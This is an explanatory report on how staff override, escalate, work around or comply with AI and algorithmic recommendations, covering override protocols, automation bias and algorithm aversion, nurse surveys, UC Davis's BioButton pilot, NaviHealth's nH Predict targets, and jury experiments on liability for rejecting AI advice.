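# What staff do when they distrust an AI recommendation, and how human-override protocols work

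## What counts as overriding an AI recommendation?

An override is an authorised person's decision to act differently from what a computer system recommended. A recommendation is any output that a person should consider before acting, such as an alert, a probability of bleeding shown to a radiologist beside a head scan, or a proposed order shown to a warehouse buyer. The system may be a machine-learning model, a statistical formula or a list of hand-written rules. Much of the vocabulary for accepting and rejecting recommendations comes from older research on alarms, automated controls and forecasting formulas.

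One organisation, the provider, usually supplies a system of this kind, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work and employs the people who see its output. A deployer may write an override protocol, a rule stating who may override or pause the system, under what conditions, and what record and follow-up are required. This record, the override log, lists each override, its reason and, if known, its outcome. The deployer can use the log to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that staff override.

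The override rate depends on what people count as an override, and some cases are hard to classify. A buyer who cuts a proposed order from 500 units to 300 has overridden the recommendation, even though she still ordered the goods. A plant operator who has a spare pump and keeps the current one running after a warning, to see whether the prediction is right, has overridden the warning by doing nothing. A nurse who closes an alert without reading it hasn't made a decision about it, but her click may look the same as an override in the log.

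### Who acts if nobody objects

Staff can use the same model under three arrangements, and what they must do to object depends on what happens if they do nothing.

In the most familiar arrangement, the system recommends and a person decides. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a factory where software reads pressure fluctuations in a pump and recommends replacing it. Before anyone issues a repair order, a person checks whether the pump really might fail and whether the cost is justified. If that person does nothing, the pump is not replaced.

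Some systems make the decision themselves and let a person reverse it. In Herrmann's warehouse example, an AI component decides to reorder goods, and other software can then choose the supplier and schedule the transport. Herrmann argues that a person must be able to review the order before it proceeds and change its timing or quantity. If nobody responds, the order goes out, whereas a recommendation that needs approval would not take effect.

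An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as changing files or sending messages, rather than only recommending them. A person may override an agent by interrupting it. Herrmann's self-parking car, though not office software, shows why timing matters. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can halt the car until they have passed, take the wheel, or tell the car to change direction further from an obstacle. These interventions work only while the car is still parking. Similarly, an employee who notices an agent's mistaken message after it has gone out can apologise for it or correct it, but can no longer override it.

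Herrmann distinguishes AI that decides case by case from AI that controls something in real time. He puts the pump between them because the monitoring is continuous but each warning is a separate case. Sorting systems by what happens when nobody responds also shows that a deployer can move a system from one arrangement to another without changing the model. If the factory lets pump warnings generate repair orders automatically, the same warning becomes a decision. The people affected may then have different worries. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, found that concerns about explanation, control and accountability take different forms depending on how authority is split between workers and AI.

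### One disputed claim

Suppose an insurer uses a model to screen household claims. The model gives a high fraud score to a claim for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe and recommends rejecting it. The handler has spoken to the plumber and looked at the photographs, and she thinks the claim is genuine.

A claims handler who doubts an AI recommendation to reject a claim can still follow it. The file will show that her decision matched the recommendation, but not that she doubted it.

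A claims handler can override an AI recommendation not to pay a claim by paying it, marking the payment as an override and recording her reason, for example that the plumber confirmed the cause by telephone. She can do this only if the insurer allows her to pay a claim of that size against the model's advice. A colleague without that permission would break the insurer's rules by making the same payment, however good the reasons.

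She can also get the customer paid without telling anyone that she disagreed. An informal override, or undocumented override, means acting against or around a recommendation without recording it as an override. She might pay from a goodwill budget that the model does not screen. Or she might use a workaround, which is an informal override that changes the inputs, timing or order of work so that the system gives or permits the desired result. If she re-enters the cause of damage as "storm", a category with lower scores, the model may then recommend payment, but the insurer's record of what destroyed the kitchen will be false.

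Herrmann uses "workaround" more broadly, for any deliberate way of handling a task that nobody planned, expected or allowed. In one borderline example about parking, a driver stands between the car and a tree so that the sensors make the car turn sooner. She is changing the input, much as the claims handler did. Herrmann nevertheless counts this as an intervention and would like the car to recognise it as one and record the obstacle, whereas the claims handler's trick depends on the system not recognising what she has done.

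If she is unsure or lacks the authority, she can escalate by passing the disputed recommendation to someone with more authority or expertise, perhaps a senior fraud investigator, who then decides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes this as an operator raising a flag to another layer of oversight when they detect a risk they cannot deal with themselves. She can also report to the people who maintain the model that it seems to go wrong on burst pipes. Reporting does not settle this claim but may help with later ones, and she can do it whether she follows, overrides or escalates the recommendation.

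Finally, she can refuse to act, neither signing the rejection nor paying the claim. The effect depends on what the system does without her. If the model only advises, the claim stays open. If the insurer's software automatically rejects flagged claims after ten days, her refusal has the same result for the customer as following the recommendation. If an agent writes and sends the rejection letters, she has to interrupt it before it sends the letter.

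### Distrust and error

The handler's distrust of the recommendation is an attitude, and what she does about it is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, separates the two and notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Neither her attitude nor her behaviour shows whether the recommendation was right, and the claim may still be fraudulent.

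An AI recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or override it, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) takes its names for these outcomes from earlier work by Schoeffer and colleagues, and reports an experiment that measured how often each one occurred. In the experiment, 240 adults who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but were not professional dealers, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw AI advice, and the researchers selected the listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The percentages below are shares of all judgements, averaged over the four versions of the display tested.

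| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental override: 20.8% |
| Recommendation wrong | Detrimental adherence: 15.3% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

Participants had some sense of when the advice was wrong, overriding about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. Participants judged 63.9% of the prices correctly, and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. They were lay people paid a fixed fee, so the figures are not a reliable guide to what trained staff do at work. Much of the research has the same limitation, since 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

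An override rate alone does not show whether staff overrode right or wrong recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with 300 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 200 are right. Staff follow 200 and override 100. If they override the 100 wrong recommendations, every final decision is correct. If they override 100 right ones instead, they also accept the 100 wrong ones, and only a third of the decisions are correct. The override rate is the same in both cases. With more than two options, the results can be worse, since a doctor may rightly reject a proposed dose and then choose another wrong one.

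In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley named the tendencies that lead to the two bad cells. They called overreliance "misuse", and neglect or underuse "disuse". They observed that disuse commonly follows false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered how rare the fault was when setting the alarm. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds falsely in 1% of the other hours, staff will hear about ten false alarms for each real one.

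Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and it belongs in the cell for detrimental adherence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept. It also describes a strict measure, which counts cases where a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong output. The concept also covers cases where the system gives no alert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems both act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The second kind of error fits the table only if the absence of an alert is treated as a recommendation to carry on.

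Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and it leads to detrimental overrides. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Those who had seen the model perform, and so seen it err, chose it less often. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human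 make larger errors did not put people off the human as much.

A single case does not prove either tendency. The handler may have sensible reasons for overriding a correct fraud score if the plumber lied to her. She may also study a recommendation closely, correctly conclude that it is wrong, and follow it anyway because her manager expects her to. That puts her in the same cell as a colleague who never looked, but her problem is not automation bias, and telling her to look harder would not help. A workforce can also show both tendencies, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI influence which one dominates. Better systems do not remove automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy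 varied.

The table also requires somebody to know the right answer, and often nobody does at the time, or ever. An insurer, for example, seldom learns whether a claim it rejected was honest. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that most research explains how people come to trust a system, not how to judge whether a particular recommendation deserves reliance. The table also leaves out what the person thought beforehand. If a handler had already decided to reject a claim before seeing the AI recommend rejection, the decision is counted in a "follow" cell even though the handler didn't rely on the AI. To avoid this, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records people's first decisions and counts only cases where they differed from the AI's advice. Few workplaces ask staff to write down their own view first, so the same count would be difficult there.

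### One output or the whole system

An override applies to a single output, whereas a pause suspends a whole system or one of its functions for everyone who uses it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the two in a hospital example. A radiologist who finds an error in an AI-generated report changes that report. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions where it has made errors, and then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor.

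The radiologist's authority covers one patient. She is entitled to disagree with the software because she is competent to read the scan without it. Suspending the tool would also change her colleagues' work and remove its correct outputs along with its wrong ones. Judging whether that is worthwhile requires results from many cases, which she can't get from one scan. A committee reviewing a month of error rates has those results, but it knows nothing about the patient now in the scanner and meets too late to correct that patient's report. So if a deployer gives staff only the power to override, they will keep correcting the same fault, and if it gives all authority to a committee, individual errors will go uncorrected.

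Herrmann gives the everyday example of an office coffee machine with a knob for adding water. Someone can turn the knob for one cup without affecting anyone else, but changing the preset alters everyone's coffee, including that of the next person, who expected to find the machine unchanged. He calls a permanent change to the settings "reconfiguration", which differs from a pause but raises the same question of who may decide for the other users.

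Overriding a recommendation affects only that case, but a pause lasts until someone ends it, so someone must be responsible for ending it. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining the motorway. They sometimes forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of a serious collision. He proposes a button that interrupts the assistant only for a set time.

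In practice, overriding an output can be hard to distinguish from suspending a system. In three of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose once whether to use the model, and the choice applied to all ten forecasts that followed. That was closer to suspending the system for oneself than to overriding an output. Staff who reject every recommendation they receive have done much the same thing, though no one in authority has decided to pause the system.

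## What do staff do when they distrust a recommendation?

No representative survey appears to have asked workers what they did the last time they thought an AI recommendation was wrong. Such a survey would need to promise anonymity, since some workers would be admitting that they broke their employer's rules. Pollsters have asked narrower questions, such as whether nurses feel safe overriding AI recommendations or whether office workers avoid the AI tools their employer provides. Several of the polls' sponsors are vendors or advocacy groups. Ethnographers, who watch people at work, can describe less visible responses better than polls can, but they can't tell how common those responses are elsewhere.

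### What nurses report

Black Book Research, an American market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 38% felt safe overriding AI and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. To avoid negative flags, 52% had changed when they documented care or the order in which they provided it. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake or hazard that could have harmed a patient but didn't.

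A nurse can belong to all of these groups, so the percentages overlap. The 38% measures how many nurses feel safe overriding, so it is not an override rate. Some who feel unsafe will override anyway when they think a patient is in danger, and some who feel safe will rarely see a reason to. The other 62% may include nurses who fear trouble with a manager, have no firm view, or use software that has no way to override. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse who openly refused to carry out an order prompted by a sepsis alert, but nobody has counted such refusals.

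It is also unclear how far distrust explains the workarounds. A nurse who finds a way to reduce alerts may think the alerts are wrong, or may think they are right but have no time for so many. The flags that 52% tried to avoid seem to be more about the nurse's own performance than the patient's condition. In the same poll, 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 51% said AI-derived data went into performance reviews or coaching.

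The Black Book figure covers both false records and true records of care given in an order the nurse thinks wrong. Suppose a hospital's software flags any nurse who records a routine check more than 15 minutes late, and a nurse is with a frightened patient when the ten o'clock check in the next bed is due. She could stay, do the check at 10:20 and enter it as done at ten, or she could leave the frightened patient to do the check on time.

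TechTarget presents the nurses' unease about overriding as the cause of their workarounds and reluctance to report, but a single poll with no comparison group can't establish that. Even a random sample of 202 nurses would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and TechTarget doesn't say how Black Book recruited its respondents. They may also encounter more AI than most nurses do. In the Black Book poll, 77% used AI within health records and decision support, whereas EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* cites a 2026 survey of 2,240 US nurses in which 44% used AI. Part of that gap may come from what each pollster counted as AI, since nurses choose to open a chatbot but alerts appear automatically.

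In its *Black Book Nurses Week Survey*, Black Book Research describes itself as independent and its audience as hospitals, insurers, investors and technology buyers. It has no obvious stake in nurses disliking AI, though trouble with hospital technology is its subject and striking findings bring it attention. An earlier survey by the firm, *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026), helps put the 49% in proportion. It found that 80.7% of 1,919 clinicians used at least one workaround every day for health technology in general, not only AI. They re-entered information that was already in another system or kept unofficial task lists, so clinicians evidently work around much software that they don't distrust.

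An older and larger survey comes from National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, which has a more obvious interest in the results. Over 2,300 nurses and members responded between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used an algorithm to calculate acuity, which is how ill or fragile a patient is, and to predict how many hours of nursing the patient would need. Of that half, 69% said their assessments did not match the computer's. About 12% of the nurses had software that generated the hand-off report for the next shift, and 48% of those said the reports didn't match their assessments. The union calls these systems algorithmic or AI without distinguishing those that learn from data from those that follow fixed rules.

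The 69% figure shows that nurses disagreed, but not how often, whether they were right, or what they did about it. The union asked whether nurses could change the output of two other kinds of tool. Where devices capture images or sound to produce pain scores or wound assessments, 29% said they could not change the result. Where software predicts a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said the same. A nurse who can't change a pain score can still check on the patient more often and write her own view in the notes. She has fewer ways to work around a staffing score, because she can't call in the extra colleague whom a higher score would have brought.

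National Nurses United published these results with a call for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care, and its affiliates were bargaining over AI at the time. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports that the union's California affiliate had protested at a conference held by the hospital group Kaiser Permanente in April 2024. By March 2025, according to OR Manager (2025), the union had staged more than 20 demonstrations and wanted protection for nurses who override AI. Members who disliked their employer's software had more reason than others to answer the union's survey. The figures are also out of date, since the survey that EMARKETER cites found that nurses' use of AI had almost tripled in the year to 2026.

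### Skipping the tool

Many office workers can avoid a tool altogether. WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) reports an online survey run by an independent agency. It covered 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders in 14 countries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. In the previous 30 days, 54% of the workers had bypassed AI tools at least once and done a task by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Only 9% of workers trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives.

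Skipping a tool differs from overriding its advice, because the person never sees the advice. A claims handler who doesn't open the fraud score may distrust the model, but she may also find it slow, lack training in it, or already know the answer.

When a claims handler decides a claim without consulting the model, the override log has no entry for it, and this can distort the override rate. If handlers consult the model on easy claims and skip it on the hard ones where they expect it to fail, they will seldom have to override it. A manager who sees only the low override rate may conclude that they trust the model.

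WalkMe describes its findings as "outright rejection", which overstates them, because the 54% would include someone who used a company chatbot 50 times in a month and wrote one email without it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, combines the 54% and the 33% and describes roughly eight in ten workers as avoiding or rejecting the technology. But he notes that WalkMe's full report does not treat the 33% who had never used AI as resisting it. They had the least training and support, and their employers had not reached them.

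Many workers who bypassed a company tool evidently did not object to AI itself. At least 45% of workers had used AI tools that their employer had not approved. If WalkMe asked the same people all these questions, at least 32% had both bypassed AI for some task and used an unapproved tool, because both groups must fit within the 67% who had used AI.

WalkMe, part of the software company SAP, sells a product that helps staff use other software, including AI. It gains if employers believe that staff are leaving expensive AI unused because they lack help. Its chief executive, Dan Adika, says in the same release that the problem is the "human side" rather than what AI can do.

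### Foot-dragging, gaming and ignoring

In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compared web newsrooms with criminal courts through fieldwork at several sites. The courts had risk-assessment tools, which estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. The newsrooms had software that counted each article's readers, so journalists were reacting to a number rather than a recommendation. Much of this technology used ordinary statistics, not machine learning. In both settings, Christin found a gap between the tools' intended and actual effects, which she calls "decoupling". She told Stanford News that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think" (*Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*).

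Christin found journalists and legal professionals limiting the influence of algorithms by foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Foot-dragging means using a tool as little as possible. For instance, a judge can leave the risk score in a case file unread and decide as she always has. If her decision goes against the score, she has informally overridden it without knowing.

Gaming means changing one's behaviour or the data to get the number one wants. An officer who thinks a young defendant should go home might choose the milder of two defensible answers on a risk questionnaire. That would be a workaround, like the claims handler's "storm", but harder to catch because neither answer is plainly false. A journalist might game a traffic counter by rewriting a headline to attract more clicks, in which case the number itself may be correct. Open critique is the easiest of these responses for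 a manager to notice.

In the journal *Social Problems*, Brayne and Christin found similar resistance among police and legal professionals who worked with predictive algorithms. These staff resisted by dragging their feet and by "data obfuscation", which means making the data less clear or less complete. Brayne and Christin trace the resentment to fears of losing skills and of closer surveillance by managers. Staff can have those fears even if a system is perfectly accurate, and the nurses who told Black Book they felt tracked may have had similar motives.

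Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible, and so less accountable, parts of an organisation rather than removing it. If the officer in the example skews the questionnaire answers to fit an opinion, the judge receives a score that appears to come only from a formula. She can't question the officer's opinion because she doesn't know it affected the score.

Professionals with full authority to disagree with an AI result may also ignore it without hiding anything. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to determine bone age (how mature a child's skeleton looks on an X-ray). The AI results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without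 reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently took the AI results into account in their final judgements. They made an effort to work out how the tool's claims related to their own knowledge, which the researchers call AI interrogation practices. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and left the AI results out of their final decisions. They broke no rule, since the diagnosis was theirs to make. But the final reports alone would not show whether a radiologist had gone back to the scan and found the tool mistaken or had never considered its result.

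Newer research adds less about staff behaviour than its dates might suggest. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, an organisation critical of AI firms, draws partly on focus groups with nurses. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day is a composite of real nurses' experiences. Susan has asked not to work a certain shift, but after a week of failing to find anyone who can override the AI scheduling system, she turns up on time. During the shift, she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. Calling her either compliant or resistant would be misleading, because she follows one system when she has no choice and routinely disputes another. Since she is a composite, her story doesn't show how often either happens.

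*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) found that the same clinicians trusted AI less for sicker patients. The study surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, compared with 47% for deteriorating ward patients and 44% for the critically ill. In interviews, 10 of 11 clinicians preferred opt-in alerts. The scenarios were hypothetical and the alerts were mock-ups, so the study measured trust, not what clinicians do when they lack it. Several of the researchers also work on a clinical trial of an AI alert, and they acknowledge that this could bias them in favour of such tools.

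### Reporting a problem: the BioButton at UC Davis

Staff who distrust a system can also take their objections to the people who decide whether to keep it. Nurses at UC Davis Health in Sacramento, California, did this with the BioButton, a small sensor that sticks to a patient's chest. In November 2023, the hospital and the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced a "transformational" BioButton programme for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients. The device takes measurements up to once a minute, including resting heart rate, resting breathing rate and skin temperature. Software notifies staff of changes that it classes as statistically significant and clinically meaningful.

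The announcement calls this analysis "algorithmic". Jason Adams, a hospital director, said the hospital could now work on AI that might "eventually" anticipate bad outcomes. The BioButton often appears in news stories about AI, but going by this description, it was closer to a statistical alarm.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis for 17 years and a representative of the California Nurses Association, asked for a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders before the rollout, as the union's contract allowed. The nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. Beebe told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers. Nurses heard instead that the device could help detect haemorrhagic stroke, or bleeding in the brain, early. She objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke.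 Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty rousing the patient, none of which the device measures.

Once the BioButton was in use, Beebe found its alerts vague because they flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics. She often followed them up and found nothing. She responded to alerts at the bedside while questioning the whole system through her union.

Beebe felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. Blum reports in *California nurses protest 'untested' AI as it proliferates in health care* that a spokesperson for the same institution, UC Davis Medical Center, told a newspaper that one nurse's concerns about false alarms from a patient monitor were akin to "fear-mongering". Blum names neither the nurse nor the monitor, so this may have been a different device.

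UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Beebe said nurses were noticing trouble much faster than the device did in the very sick patients who stood to benefit most. The hospital said it had tried the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage. Both explanations could be true, but the hospital did not mention the union or the nurses' objections. Those objections may have influenced the evaluation, or the hospital may have reached the same view from its own comparison. Nurses had to deal with the alerts for about a year after they first raised their doubts.

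Leaders at Houston Methodist, in Texas, viewed the same device much more favourably. KFF Health News reports that the hospital was the first to use the BioButton for all patients outside intensive care. Its vice president Sarah Pletcher says that staff catch problems earlier and patients do better. National Nurses United fears that hospitals want such devices to spend less on labour. A transplant unit may already watch its patients so closely that another sensor adds little, whereas on an ordinary ward the sensor may pick up changes between a nurse's visits. If so, nurses' distrust of the BioButton could be justified in Sacramento but not in Houston.

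## Why do staff follow recommendations they distrust?

Adam Hart, of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, is the Nevada nurse who refused an order prompted by a sepsis alert. He told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. According to an earlier account in the Manila Bulletin, the hospital's protocol was to give a large dose of intravenous fluids immediately. The charge nurse told Hart to start them.

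Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that so much fluid could overwhelm her body and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

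This is Hart's account. The alert may have been correct, since a patient with failing kidneys can also have sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for after the alert. The prediction reached him as an order from a colleague, so he could not act on his doubts without disobeying it. A nurse with fewer than Hart's 14 years at the hospital, or with no physician within earshot, might have had the same doubts and given the fluids.

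### Persuasion and pressure

Two nurses might give fluids after such an alert for different reasons. One barely examines the patient because the system has flagged sepsis, and she believes fluids are right. This is automation bias. The other sees the catheter and thinks fluids are dangerous, but gives them because she expects trouble if she doesn't. She is complying under pressure. The patient's record may look the same in both cases.

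A hospital could tell the two nurses apart by asking each of them, in confidence, what she had thought. It could also do so by promising not to discipline nurses who withhold fluids and explain why. The nurse who saw the catheter would then withhold fluids, while the one who trusted the alert would still give them.

A more accurate system would not necessarily cure automation bias. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment in which recruiters received AI help of differing quality. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School concludes from the experiment that the combined performance of people and AI may not improve as fast as the AI does. The institute advises managers to keep employees "wide awake at the wheel". Staff who follow recommendations under pressure are already alert, so they need a different remedy.

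Sometimes a rule requires staff to act on alerts they distrust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. The rule has a rationale, since staff can't tell which alerts are false without checking. Kaiser said that its tools support clinicians, who make the final decision, and that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously.

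### A target for matching the prediction

An employer can also pressure staff by measuring how closely they follow a system's predictions. The best-documented case is at NaviHealth, which manages care for health insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, has owned it since 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated NaviHealth for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

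NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million, then gives a target discharge date. STAT calls it both an algorithm and AI. Such a comparison could use ordinary statistics or machine learning, and NaviHealth has disclosed little about its data.

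Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, run the tool and gather the medical records. They then decide whether to press for more care or recommend that the insurer stop paying. A physician employed by NaviHealth makes the final decision, so a case manager who thinks the prediction is wrong can argue for a longer stay but can't approve one.

In 2022, according to the internal documents, NaviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023, it lowered the limit to less than 1%. The limit applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, so ten patients with a total of 100 predicted days could stay for 101 days at most.

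That target leaves little room for disagreement. One patient who stays an extra week uses up the allowance for 700 predicted days, or about 41 patients at 17 days each. A case manager could still meet the target if other patients left early. The 2023 target included "short stays", in which a patient chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. If those stays counted like any others, a patient who relapsed and soon went back to hospital would have improved the case manager's figures.

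Former employees told Ross and Herman that supervisors questioned staff who departed from the predictions and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. They said missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. (Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and private insurers run the plans that NaviHealth manages.) Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. Her missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, were another stated reason.

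Staff also had reason to think objecting was pointless. In 2021, employees complained internally that a physician reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care. Two of the patients they discussed still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth later said it trains reviewers to read all the documents and did not know of these complaints. Lynch and the other case managers interviewed said the company denied most of their requests for extensions.

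Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but complained that managers had turned its forecasts into deadlines. This distrust is narrower than rejecting the whole system, and a more accurate model would not fully resolve it, because even a forecast that is right on average will be too short for many patients.

UnitedHealth denies that NaviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees an incentive to do so. It says that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it judges staff on many factors. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and that nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. The company does not dispute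 that the target existed, but it disputes the former employees' account of how supervisors used it, and the documents can't settle which account is right.

In November 2023, the estates of former patients led a proposed class action against UnitedHealth (the Lokken case). According to the summary of the complaint in Mployer Advisor's *Insurance AI Is Going To Court* (2023), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict underestimates the care patients need, that UnitedHealth knowingly benefits from wrongful denials, and that patients who challenge denials win about 90% of the time. These are allegations, not court findings. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it isn't the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and those with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal.

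Managers may penalise disagreement with AI advice even without a formal target. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which managers awarded bonuses to decision-makers who had received AI advice. The managers gave lower bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when those people had worked harder and reached a better decision. TechRadar does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference, so the experiment shows only that the effect can occur.

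### What a jury might think

Clinicians also have to consider what would happen if a harmed patient sued. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who rejected AI advice. The study recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding most of the others for failing comprehension checks.

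Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implied less liability.

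Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
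| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice. In the 2020 experiment, a doctor scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended the other dose, whether the doctor gave the standard or the nonstandard one. In the 2023 experiment, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses. Participants may have become less impressed by AI, but the smaller difference could also be due to changes in the instructions and the wording of the question.

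The doctor in the weakest position rejected the AI's advice to give standard care. Hart was in a similar position, because the alert called for fluids, which were also the hospital's routine treatment. If jurors judged nurses as they judged these doctors, he would have been legally safer giving the fluids, even if they had harmed the patient. Still, the 2023 participants rated even the doctor who rejected standard care above the midpoint of the scale.

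German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too preferred a colleague who accepted advice to give the standard dose (6.03) over one who rejected it (5.31). A clinician can't assume that a panel of doctors would ignore the AI's advice.

Radiologists face a related problem when they dismiss something AI has marked on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist if AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without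 using AI.

Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that half the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed. That fell to a third when the researchers also told participants the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Jurors who know that an AI often raises false alarms can more easily understand why a radiologist dismissed one.

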